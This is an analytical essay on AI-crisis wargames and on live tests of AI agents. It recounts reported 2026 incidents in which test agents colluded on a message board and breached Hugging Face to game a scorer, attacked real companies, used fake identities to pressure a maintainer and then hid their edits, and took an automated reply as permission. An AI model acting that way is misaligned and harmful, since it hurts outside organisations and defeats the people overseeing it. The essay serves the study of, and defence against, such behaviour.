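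The experts should also predict the model's choices before seeing them, which none of the studies above asked anyone to do. Lamparth and colleagues measured what experts would do themselves. A person playing the AI needs a different skill, predicting what the model would do, which they could have even if they disagreed with all its moves.

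## How the hazards compare: real AI agents in tests, and people at a table

The models in those wargames could only describe their moves. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each discovered that models with real tools had attacked people or organisations outside the tests. In all three cases the models were working on hacking challenges, which required them to break into practice systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that public versions have, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do.

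### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated what the agents did instead. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an agent with an impossible task improvised a message board on the evening of 8 July and asked for help. More than 50 others joined within a few hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

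The agents divided up the work, with one giving assignments to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out.

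The agents still did real damage. OpenAI found that they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own network, and they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face made the intrusion public on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, knowing that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July.

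OpenAI could have stopped this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The leaders handling that outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI closed some of the gaps and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the new message board appeared. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

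A tabletop exercise could have tested this part of OpenAI's defences without any agents. An organiser would only have had to give the on-call staff an alarm like the one of 27 June and ask who could stop the run and who else needed to know. OpenAI has since required responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An exercise could usefully test whether a tired engineer would follow that rule and halt an expensive run at three in the morning.

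The evidence about the agents is unusually good, though incomplete. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They did not examine the company's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which had little reason to invent them. OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach deserves more caution, because the company refined that monitoring during the investigation, once it knew what to look for.

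### Models that took real companies for props

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) identifies six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to escape.

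Each of the three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In four runs it took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised every time that the system was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. Early on, the model's reasoning noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
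- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That description fits the open connection and Mythos 5's mistake, but it fits Opus 4.7's behavior less well. Opus 4.7 didn't stop in any of its four runs, and in two of them it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic finds it encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents can't establish a trend.

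The defenders did worse here than at Hugging Face. The earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic found it in late July. By the time of its report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester who ran the same set-up a few hundred times would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong and could have concluded it was safe.

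### AISI's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. Mythos 5 acted this way in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

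In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who also suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it considered several cases close calls because human vigilance had stopped the agent, and no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

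On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and ended every run within an hour. By then the activity had been going on for about three days.

It is not entirely clear how far the agents disobeyed. OpenAI says the instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. AISI concedes that it never specifically told them to leave people on the internet alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task legitimately.

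### A real model in a simulated world

AISI tested whether OpenAI's next model would behave like this, but did not connect it to the internet. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), language models simulated everything around the model under test. Each time GPT-6 Astra tried to do something, a simulating model made up the result, so none of its actions touched a real system. This differs from a tabletop exercise, in which real officials respond to an invented attacker, because AISI placed a real attacker in an invented environment.

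GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automatic.

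This kind of test removes most, but not all, of the danger. The model may write malicious code or an attack plan that would work elsewhere, so the transcripts can themselves be dangerous. A version of the model without its usual filters also has to run on somebody's computers, where someone might steal it. The protection lasts only while nothing carries out what the model writes, so if testers connect even one real tool to make the scene more convincing, they are again relying on that tool's isolation, as Anthropic unknowingly was.

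The results may also be misleading. AISI says the main limitation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation. The case of Mythos 5 suggests that noticing could make a model behave worse than usual. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and it acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of finding failures that no previous model has shown. Writers of tabletop scenarios face the same problem.

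A closed cyber range, where a model attacks real software but cannot reach anything outside, is more realistic than a tabletop exercise. AISI spent five months building one called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two models had solved it in all 23 completed runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a fault in the range gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The fault spoiled part of the measurement, but it harmed nobody because the internet was off. A similar mistake at Irregular gave Claude access to three organisations.

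Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team and nobody responding to the attack, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out. The range can therefore show that a network's technical defences fail, but not whether an organisation would notice the attack in time and agree on what to do. Tabletop exercises can test that human response but not the technical defences.

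### What earlier exercises had contained

Players of the earlier exercises would have recognized some of what happened in July. Like the players of RAND's Robot Insurgency, Hugging Face had to ask whose agents had attacked it. The unclear early signs at OpenAI resembled the opening of the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise, and players of the AI Futures Project's exercise had faced AIs that deceived people.

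Other features seem to be missing from the published accounts:

- **A trivial motive.** The agents in Robot Insurgency had no known motive, and the AI that Steven Adler played wanted to preserve itself. The agents at OpenAI wanted to pass a test.
- **Disagreement among the attackers.** Some OpenAI agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left. Others vetoed particular tactics or sabotaged a transfer of private data. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one person usually spoke for all the AIs, although the player in one game did have some of them come into conflict.
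- **An attacker that thinks it is in an exercise.** The players in these games always faced an AI that knew its attack was real.
- **Defenders without a title.** An engineer on call and a volunteer who maintained a piece of software made some of the decisions that mattered most. The exercises mostly cast ministers, agency heads and company executives.
- **An embarrassed ally.** In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a portal for the country's Medicare statistics, as Help Net Security reports. American players had worried about attacks on the United States, but here an American company's agent had entered a friendly government's system.

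This doesn't show that the exercises failed to foresee the breaches. Their organisers did not ask players to predict how the first serious incident would begin, and most sessions left no public record, so a game with one of these features may well have taken place. One of METR's investigators wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her, but she was not reporting on an exercise.

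The record supports two narrower criticisms of AISI's expectations. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its forecast for Zero Energy was also wrong. OpenAI seems instead to have failed to prepare for a problem already described in print. In 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND warned that AI companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for an emergency response. OpenAI did have a response plan, and after the breach it set out to give the plan clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a run.

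### The hazards of exercises themselves

Exercises without a live agent have caused trouble too, mostly because somebody outside the room misread them or took an idea from them.

#### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practised moving from a conventional war in Europe to a nuclear one. They exchanged messages and launched nothing. But relations with the Soviet Union were very bad. A Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station new missiles in West Germany. During the exercise, Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

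People still dispute how close this came to disaster. An American intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board disagreed, finding in a review made public in 2015 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger without knowing it. The historian Simon Miles argued in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using sources from the former Eastern bloc, that the Soviet side knew it was watching an exercise. The alert is good evidence that some commanders were taking precautions, but not that anyone in Moscow was considering a first strike. Even on the milder reading, the episode is worrying because a matching American alert could have looked like confirmation.

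A few officials talking in a conference room are unlikely to set off anything similar. The risk grows when staff use real communications or move real forces. For example, if the US government rehearsed cutting Chinese data centres off the internet and sent the orders over working channels, Beijing might see the preparations and not know they were part of an exercise.

Armed forces guard against this by marking messages as exercise traffic and by announcing exercises. In the Stockholm agreement of 1986, 35 states promised to give at least 42 days' notice of manoeuvres with 13,000 troops or more. An exercise involving only headquarters staff would have fallen below that threshold, and a rehearsal for an AI crisis would involve even fewer troops. Another safeguard is to keep practice data away from live systems. In November 1979 a simulated Soviet missile attack got into the live computers of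 NORAD, the North American air defence command, and fighters took off before officers had established that the attack wasn't real. NORAD then built a separate site for testing.

#### Attack ideas in published scenarios

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The best-known example is public warnings about biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily they could be made. A journalist found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

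Those warnings did not come from an exercise, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an attacker copying a published exercise. But a scenario could do the same, since it identifies a target and explains why defenders worry about it. For example, RAND's discussion of attribution in Robot Insurgency could help someone frame China for an attack, though governments need that information too.

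Organisers protect themselves mainly by leaving out technical details, as RAND did in Viral Uplift and CSIS did in the Red Kraken exercise. Incident reports pose a greater hazard because they describe attacks that worked. The usual safeguard is to warn whoever can fix the flaw before publishing. OpenAI, for example, told the maker of the affected software about one vulnerability in July and published its account in August. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

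#### Pandemic exercises taken for plots

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held Event 201, a tabletop exercise about a new coronavirus that kills 65 million people. COVID-19 appeared within weeks, and many people online took the exercise as proof that its organisers had planned the pandemic or known about it. In January 2020 the centre said in a statement that Event 201 had not been a prediction. The organisers had also streamed the exercise and published its materials. None of this stopped the rumours, but it let journalists check them.

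It happened again two years later. In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American foundation) and the Munich Security Conference ran an exercise about a terrorist attack with an engineered monkeypox virus. They set the attack in May 2022, the month a real mpox outbreak came to light.

Exercises on AI attacks invite the same suspicion, perhaps with better reason, because AI companies take part in them and also build the systems that might attack. The companies' private rehearsals of attacks on banks and power grids would look especially bad after a real blackout. Inventing the country, company and date is an easy safeguard, and RAND already does this in part with its fictional FlowGPT. Publishing the scenario before any real event is a stronger safeguard against a charge of concealment, but it conflicts with keeping attack ideas from spreading. Publishing a summary that leaves out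 the methods is probably the best compromise.

#### Stories that outrun the evidence

In June 2001 former senior officials played the National Security Council in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States. The designers assumed that each early case would infect ten others. Later that year Raymond Gani and Steve Leach used historical outbreaks to estimate the number at roughly 3.5 to 6, so the epidemic in the exercise may have grown much faster than a real one would. By then participants had described the exercise to Congress. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox, but only about 40,000 were vaccinated.

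Dark Winter was at most one cause of that plan. The anthrax letters of 2001 and fears about Iraq's weapons would have pushed the government in the same direction. Still, a politician who has watched former colleagues lose control of a simulated epidemic will probably remember the experience better than the number its outcome depended on. The same could happen with AI. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which drew on its writers' own role-playing games.

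Dark Winter's organisers published their assumptions, so critics could challenge the figure of ten infections per case. *AI 2027* has two endings and discusses how far its timing could be off. Sponsors could also run the exercise once with a milder assumption. If officials still struggle to decide who is in charge when each case infects only three people, that finding does not depend on the disputed number.

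### What each option tests, costs and could let out

| Option | What it tests | What it costs | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a table, with an invented attacker | Authority, attribution and coordination | A few hours for ten to twenty people, plus preparation | Attack ideas, rumours and exaggerated fears |
| Real model, with language models simulating its surroundings | What the model attempts | Computing, and staff to read the transcripts | Malicious code or attack plans in the transcripts |
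| Real model on a closed cyber range | What the model can do against real software | For Zero Energy, five months of building and a median of $168 or $429 per successful run, depending on the model | The agent's actions, if the isolation fails |
| Real model with internet access | How the model acts among real people and systems | Little extra to set up, but a long investigation if it goes wrong | The agent's actions, against anyone it can reach |
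| Human hackers on working networks | Detection and response by real staff | Skilled people and disrupted services | Disruption and stolen data, until someone calls the hackers off |

Testers can easily be wrong about whether their test environment is closed. OpenAI and Irregular both believed that theirs was. A sensible precaution is to assume that the isolation will fail and work out what the model could then reach, before deciding whether the research question is worth that risk.

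Many questions about institutions don't require live AI agents. A hospital that wants to know who may disconnect its network at night can find out in an afternoon with a scripted tabletop exercise. To make the script realistic, the organisers can borrow events from transcripts that AISI and others have collected, such as an agent that asks for permission and treats an automatic reply as a yes. Live agents are easier to justify when the question concerns the agents themselves or the software they attack, but even then AISI got its figures on GPT-6 Astra without giving the model access to any real systems.

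## Where human players underestimate AI attackers, and what designers do about it

A scenario built from transcripts of real incidents covers only attacks that somebody has already seen. Adding unseen attacks is hard because, as Thomas Schelling wrote in his 1987 essay "The Role of War Games and Exercises", a person cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him", however rigorous the analysis. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces part of the essay in *Thomas Schelling* (2020).

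Schelling saw this as a reason to hold games, because an opponent can make a move that the first player didn't list, and analysis can't supply that. He agreed that people also learn faster in a game and feel freer to try out policies, but he thought ordinary analysis could in principle produce the same insights.

This works best when the player is roughly as capable as the real opponent. An American who played the Soviet leader in a Cold War game was probably about as clever as the man he represented, and specialists could tell him what he didn't know about Moscow. But an AI attacker may know more than everyone in the room. The attacking player, the defenders and the facilitator could then all leave its best move off their lists, and the debrief wouldn't reveal the omission because the same people hold it.

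How much this matters depends on how far human players fall short of AI attackers. The best-measured gap is in persuasion. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents worked quickly, covertly, in large numbers and for odd reasons, but no people attempted the same thing for comparison. The cases for gaps in breadth of knowledge and long-term patience rest mostly on argument.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Software randomly assigned them an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

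The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000, or £10 among the randomly chosen laypeople. The "selected laypeople" were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

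| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points. A random layperson had a little over a third of that effect, and an elite debater about two-thirds. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

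The coached debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. Their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply with less than a second's delay. It lost its lead only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to the debaters' pace, about 55 words every 92 seconds, and it then tied with the coached debaters.

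Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins mainly by supplying more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Inaccurate claims seemed to persuade about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. But the number of claims is probably not the whole explanation, because the slowed AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and persuaded no better. Coaching had raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, to only four or five per conversation.

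In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence.

When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither effect on donations had lasted.

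A person who types an AI attacker's messages in an exercise will therefore probably be less persuasive than the AI would be. The figures don't measure how often an AI could talk an engineer into leaving a server running. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, and the most they could lose was £1. An engineer would have more at stake and might ring a colleague first.

Designers can make an AI attacker persuasive without giving it secret files on its targets. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites conflicting research on how much personalisation helps. One group found that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects.

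### Speed, numbers and knowledge

A fast AI attacker could try something, fail and try something else before the defenders had met, but most exercises give each side one set of moves per turn. If a water company changes its passwords, an AI agent might test a hundred other ways in by lunchtime, while the person playing it waits half an hour for the next turn to name one. A turn that represents a month hides these repeated attempts, and would also hide the few hours in which OpenAI's agents began to organise themselves before attacking Hugging Face.

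About 700 agents took part in that attack. Human players can underestimate how much so many agents do, because a player can announce an attack on every hospital in the country but can't work out 700 separate attempts. The facilitator will probably treat the attempts as one large attack. The defenders then face one big decision, when the real difficulty may be forty small ones that reach different people at the same time. Players are also likely to assume that the copies cooperate closely, which OpenAI's agents did not.

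Broad knowledge would matter most for attacks that draw on several fields. A flaw in a power company's billing software might be harmless unless someone also knows how the electricity market sets prices and when the company services its turbines. A security expert, a trader and an engineer might each overlook the combination.

The evidence for this gap is indirect. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI led on all ten policy issues, including those that opposing debaters had chosen and researched. AISI's specialists also underestimated how soon a model would get through their Zero Energy cyber range. Neither result shows an AI inventing an attack that spans several fields and that a mixed group of experts would have missed.

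### Waiting, hiding and strange goals

An AI attacker might gain more by waiting than by acting. In the AI Futures Project's Washington game, an AI survived a worldwide shutdown by hiding on a few computers. One of the players argues in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that such an AI, if it faced only humans, could wait until it found a way to turn people against each other or to build better technology at a secret base.

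Real agents have already hidden their actions, as one did in AISI's tests, but no comparable record exists of a model deliberately waiting for months. A two-week test is too short to show this, and a model that did it well would leave little evidence. Waiting also carries risks that the argument can leave out. The company might replace the model, or engineers might wipe the server it is hiding on.

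People can be patient too, as spies who wait years for an assignment show, but a game gives players little reason to be. In a four-hour session with eight turns, a player whose AI lies low for six turns sits idle for three hours.

An AI attacker's goals may be the hardest part of the role for human players to imagine. Any student would understand wanting to know how a test is scored, but few would break into another company to find out, as OpenAI's agents did. Defenders who assume that an attacker wants money, secrets or survival may guard the wrong things, and may offer it a bargain it has no reason to accept.

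This incident shows that strange goals occur, but not that human players would fail to think of them, because nobody had asked a group of players to guess. Rolling dice, as in Steven Adler's session, can only produce goals that the designers have thought of, so Schelling's problem applies to the designers too.

### Gaps made by the exercise

Even an ideal player would have too little time to plan. If a half-hour turn represents three months, an AI could work for all of the roughly 2,200 hours in that period, about 4,400 times as long as its player has, not counting any copies of the AI.

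Facilitators also filter out unusual moves, which are the moves organisers most want from an AI player. Like Van Riper in Millennium Challenge, a player who proposes an odd plan for an AI has to convince a facilitator, who may have only a minute to decide. Facilitators approve familiar plans, such as switching off the power, much more readily. They could at least record each move they reject and why, so that specialists could review the rulings later.

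Some players hold back. A participant in Cold War crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, that the organisers tried to put teams in situations that called for fairly aggressive action. The organisers expected a quick nuclear escalation, so they designed the first of these games to study the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, but after many games nothing much had happened there.

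This restraint may have been accurate, since real leaders might have been just as careful. It is more worrying in someone playing a misaligned AI, who may feel bad about killing millions of people even in fiction, or may not want to end the game for everyone in the first hour. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) used three gaming experiments at RAND to examine how violence in games compares with violence in crises. Players can also err in the other direction by becoming reckless on the last turn, as may have happened in Intelligence Rising.

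### Giving the AI too much

A facilitator who knows that human players are weaker than the AI may overcorrect, as the players in the Washington game may have done when they judged that the hidden AI would win. Schelling's point is a good reason to doubt that a defence is complete, but it doesn't show whether a particular attack succeeds.

A facilitator's ruling can underestimate an AI's cleverness and overestimate its power at once. Suppose a player has the AI send a bank a forged email, and the facilitator rules that it works because the AI is superhumanly intelligent. A real AI might have chosen a better plan, and a clerk might have stopped this one by phoning to check. The bank's team then loses to an attack it could have beaten, without learning anything about the better plan.

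Players can easily overlook limits on computing power. Suppose an AI has hidden on stolen servers that can generate 1,000 words a second in total. It could run 100 agents at ten words a second each, or 1,000 agents at one word a second, which is less than twice the pace of Hackenburg's debaters. It could not run 1,000 agents at ten words a second without more servers, so a player who claims both numbers and speed should have to say where the extra servers come from.

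Physical work is slower still. The agents in Robot Insurgency began taking over factories within a week. A factory needs deliveries, spare parts and electricity, and its workers can walk out or cut the power. A script that leaves these out removes many of the chances for people to stop the attack.

Even after talking to an AI, 52 per cent of the participants who had opposed a policy still did not support it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI must get past login and verification systems to reach its target, and that few people may talk to it at length outside a paid study. However, they found little evidence that people discount a message when they know an AI wrote it.

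Scripts often give the attacker new technology and leave the defenders with the old. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, lists ways to slow airborne diseases, such as devices that detect an infection within hours and better methods of strengthening the immune system. He thinks that together they might cut the spread by a factor of 10 to 20. If each patient would otherwise infect eight people, a tenfold reduction brings this to 0.8, and the outbreak shrinks. His estimate is rough, and most countries have few of these defences. But a scenario set in 2030 that leaves hospitals as they were in 2020 also rests on a guess about defences, usually an unexplained one.

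Defenders might have powerful AI systems too. Under the researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", AIs that share human aims could compete for control as effectively as rogue ones, so the outcome would depend mostly on which side had more resources. The Washington player finds this too optimistic, but a facilitator who gives the attacker superhuman help should still decide openly whether the defenders have any.

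A resource sheet would reduce both kinds of error. The player would write down the computing power, money, time and human help that each AI move uses, and the facilitator would subtract them from a fixed stock. The player could then propose very strange moves, provided the AI had enough resources left.

### How many games it takes

If players think of a strategy with probability q in each game, and the games are independent, the chance that the strategy never appears in n games is (1 − q)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for 4 games, the number of Robot Insurgency runs, and for 43 games, the number of Intelligence Rising games in the *Futures* study.

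| Chance per game that players think of it | Still unseen after 4 games | Still unseen after 43 games |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 1% |
| 5% | 81% | 11% |
| 2% | 92% | 42% |
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Forty-three games would probably reveal a strategy that one group in twenty thinks of, but could easily miss one that only one group in fifty thinks of. An organiser would need 149 games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the rarer strategy. Playing more games would not reveal a strategy that people never think of.

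When facilitators reject moves, rare strategies are even less likely to affect a game. If players propose a strategy in 2 per cent of games but facilitators reject it nine times in ten, it affects only 0.2 per cent of games. The chance that it affects none of 43 games is 92 per cent, the same as for four games without rejections.

A similar calculation applies to a defence that has never failed. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 6.7 per cent for 43 runs and 53 per cent for four, so four successes in a row are compatible with a defence that fails half the time.

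These figures hold only if the games are independent, and games with the same facilitator are not. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a facilitator considers a strategy possible, in which case it appears in 10 per cent of games. Otherwise the facilitator always rejects it. The strategy still has an average chance of 2 per cent of appearing in each game. But if the same person runs all 43 games, the chance that it never appears is 80 per cent instead of 42.

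The same problem weakens the bound on a defence's failure rate. Three people ran the 43 Intelligence Rising games. If each facilitator's beliefs always decided whether a defence held, 43 successes would amount to three independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 6.7 to 63 per cent. That is the extreme case, and the true bound would lie between those figures. A shared script has a similar effect, because 43 runs that start from the same attack mostly test how well a defence handles that attack.

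Even with perfect independence, the bound would apply only to attackers like the ones who played. More skilled attackers may easily succeed where those players failed.

### Remedies

Organisers have most often tried to correct for this underestimation by assuming that the AI's attack succeeds, as in Robot Insurgency and RAND's European exercises. They then don't have to invent a brilliant attack, but they may credit the AI with too much. Granting the AI one successful step at a time would limit this problem. For example, the facilitator could announce that the AI has an administrator's password and let the players find out whether their other safeguards contain the AI.

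Designers can easily give the AI's player more time, but the timing probably matters. Hackenburg's debaters couldn't close the gap with the AI by preparing beforehand, but slowing the AI during the conversation closed it. This suggests giving the extra time during play, either by stopping the defenders' clock while the AI's player thinks or by allowing that player an hour for each turn and the defenders ten minutes. The evidence is only suggestive, because slowing an AI to human speed doesn't prove that people with more time could match a fast AI. No exercise on AI attackers seems to have publicly tested giving the two sides unequal time.

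Several people could play the AI together, each handling a different specialty or group of copies. The NSA's red team in Eligible Receiver worked as a group, but in the AI Futures Project's exercise one person has usually played all the AIs. A team can pursue more attacks at once, but it also spends time arguing. Its members might do better to act separately and share a message board, much as OpenAI's agents did.

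Giving human players extra information can make up for some of the intelligence they lack. A player who sees the defenders' secret orders will exploit their gaps about as well as one who guesses the orders brilliantly. CSIS's Red Kraken seems to have had some of this advantage. Seeing everything would make the AI omniscient, so a designer could make each look use up some of its computing power. But knowing the defenders' plans doesn't help a player think of a new kind of attack.

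A panel of experts can improve the odds of finding a strategy that an AI attacker might use. If each of ten specialists independently has a 2 per cent chance of thinking of a strategy, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Ten people with the same training would share blind spots, so the panel should include people with different training, and they should write their lists before they talk. The people who commented on *AI 2027* helped with a forecast, not with choosing an attacker's moves during a game. A list of expert attack ideas can also be dangerous, so the panel should describe the effects of attacks and leave out the steps for carrying them out.

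Language models could help the person playing the attacker by suggesting moves from many fields within seconds. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an Arctic wargame that explored whether AI could play the adversary itself. It concludes that a credible AI adversary needs transparent decision logic and detailed objectives, and that future systems should include leadership dynamics, institutional constraints and strategic culture. The last three matter for a model that represents a government, but they would be less useful for simulating a rogue AI, which has no ministries or generals. A facilitator would still need to see why the simulated AI chose a move.

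There is little evidence on how much such help improves a human player's performance. Hackenburg's coaching tool showed debaters the AI's answers only after their conversations, and the experiments didn't let them paste in text during a conversation. In a simple test, one group of red-team players would work alone and another would work with a model. Judges would then look for workable ideas in the plans without knowing which group produced them. Organisers should use several models, because a single model advising every red team would give all the runs the same blind spots.

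Repeated runs with new attackers address the problem most directly. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts a 1964 debate about crisis games between Schelling, Robert Levine and William Jones, in drafts that circulated inside RAND. Schelling compared the problem to a drawing with a hidden face. The artist can't tell how hard the face is to find and has to show the picture to someone who hasn't seen it. Similarly, a defence planner needs attackers who don't know the plan's intended answer, and each attacker can fill that role only once.

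*Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* (Niblack and Kanter, 1990) describes RAND's attempt to design a repeatable crisis game, with a system for recording play and key variables that researchers could change between runs. An exercise on AI attackers could be repeated in the same way, using a written defence plan, dozens of new attackers and several facilitators, and changing one thing at a time.

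Good records would also help organisers decide when to stop. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 43 attackers each used one main strategy, and ten strategies appeared only once, the chance that the next attacker would use a new one is about 10 in 43, or 23 per cent, so the organisers should keep going. If every strategy had appeared several times, more players of the same sort would probably add little, and the organisers would do better to recruit different people or use a model.
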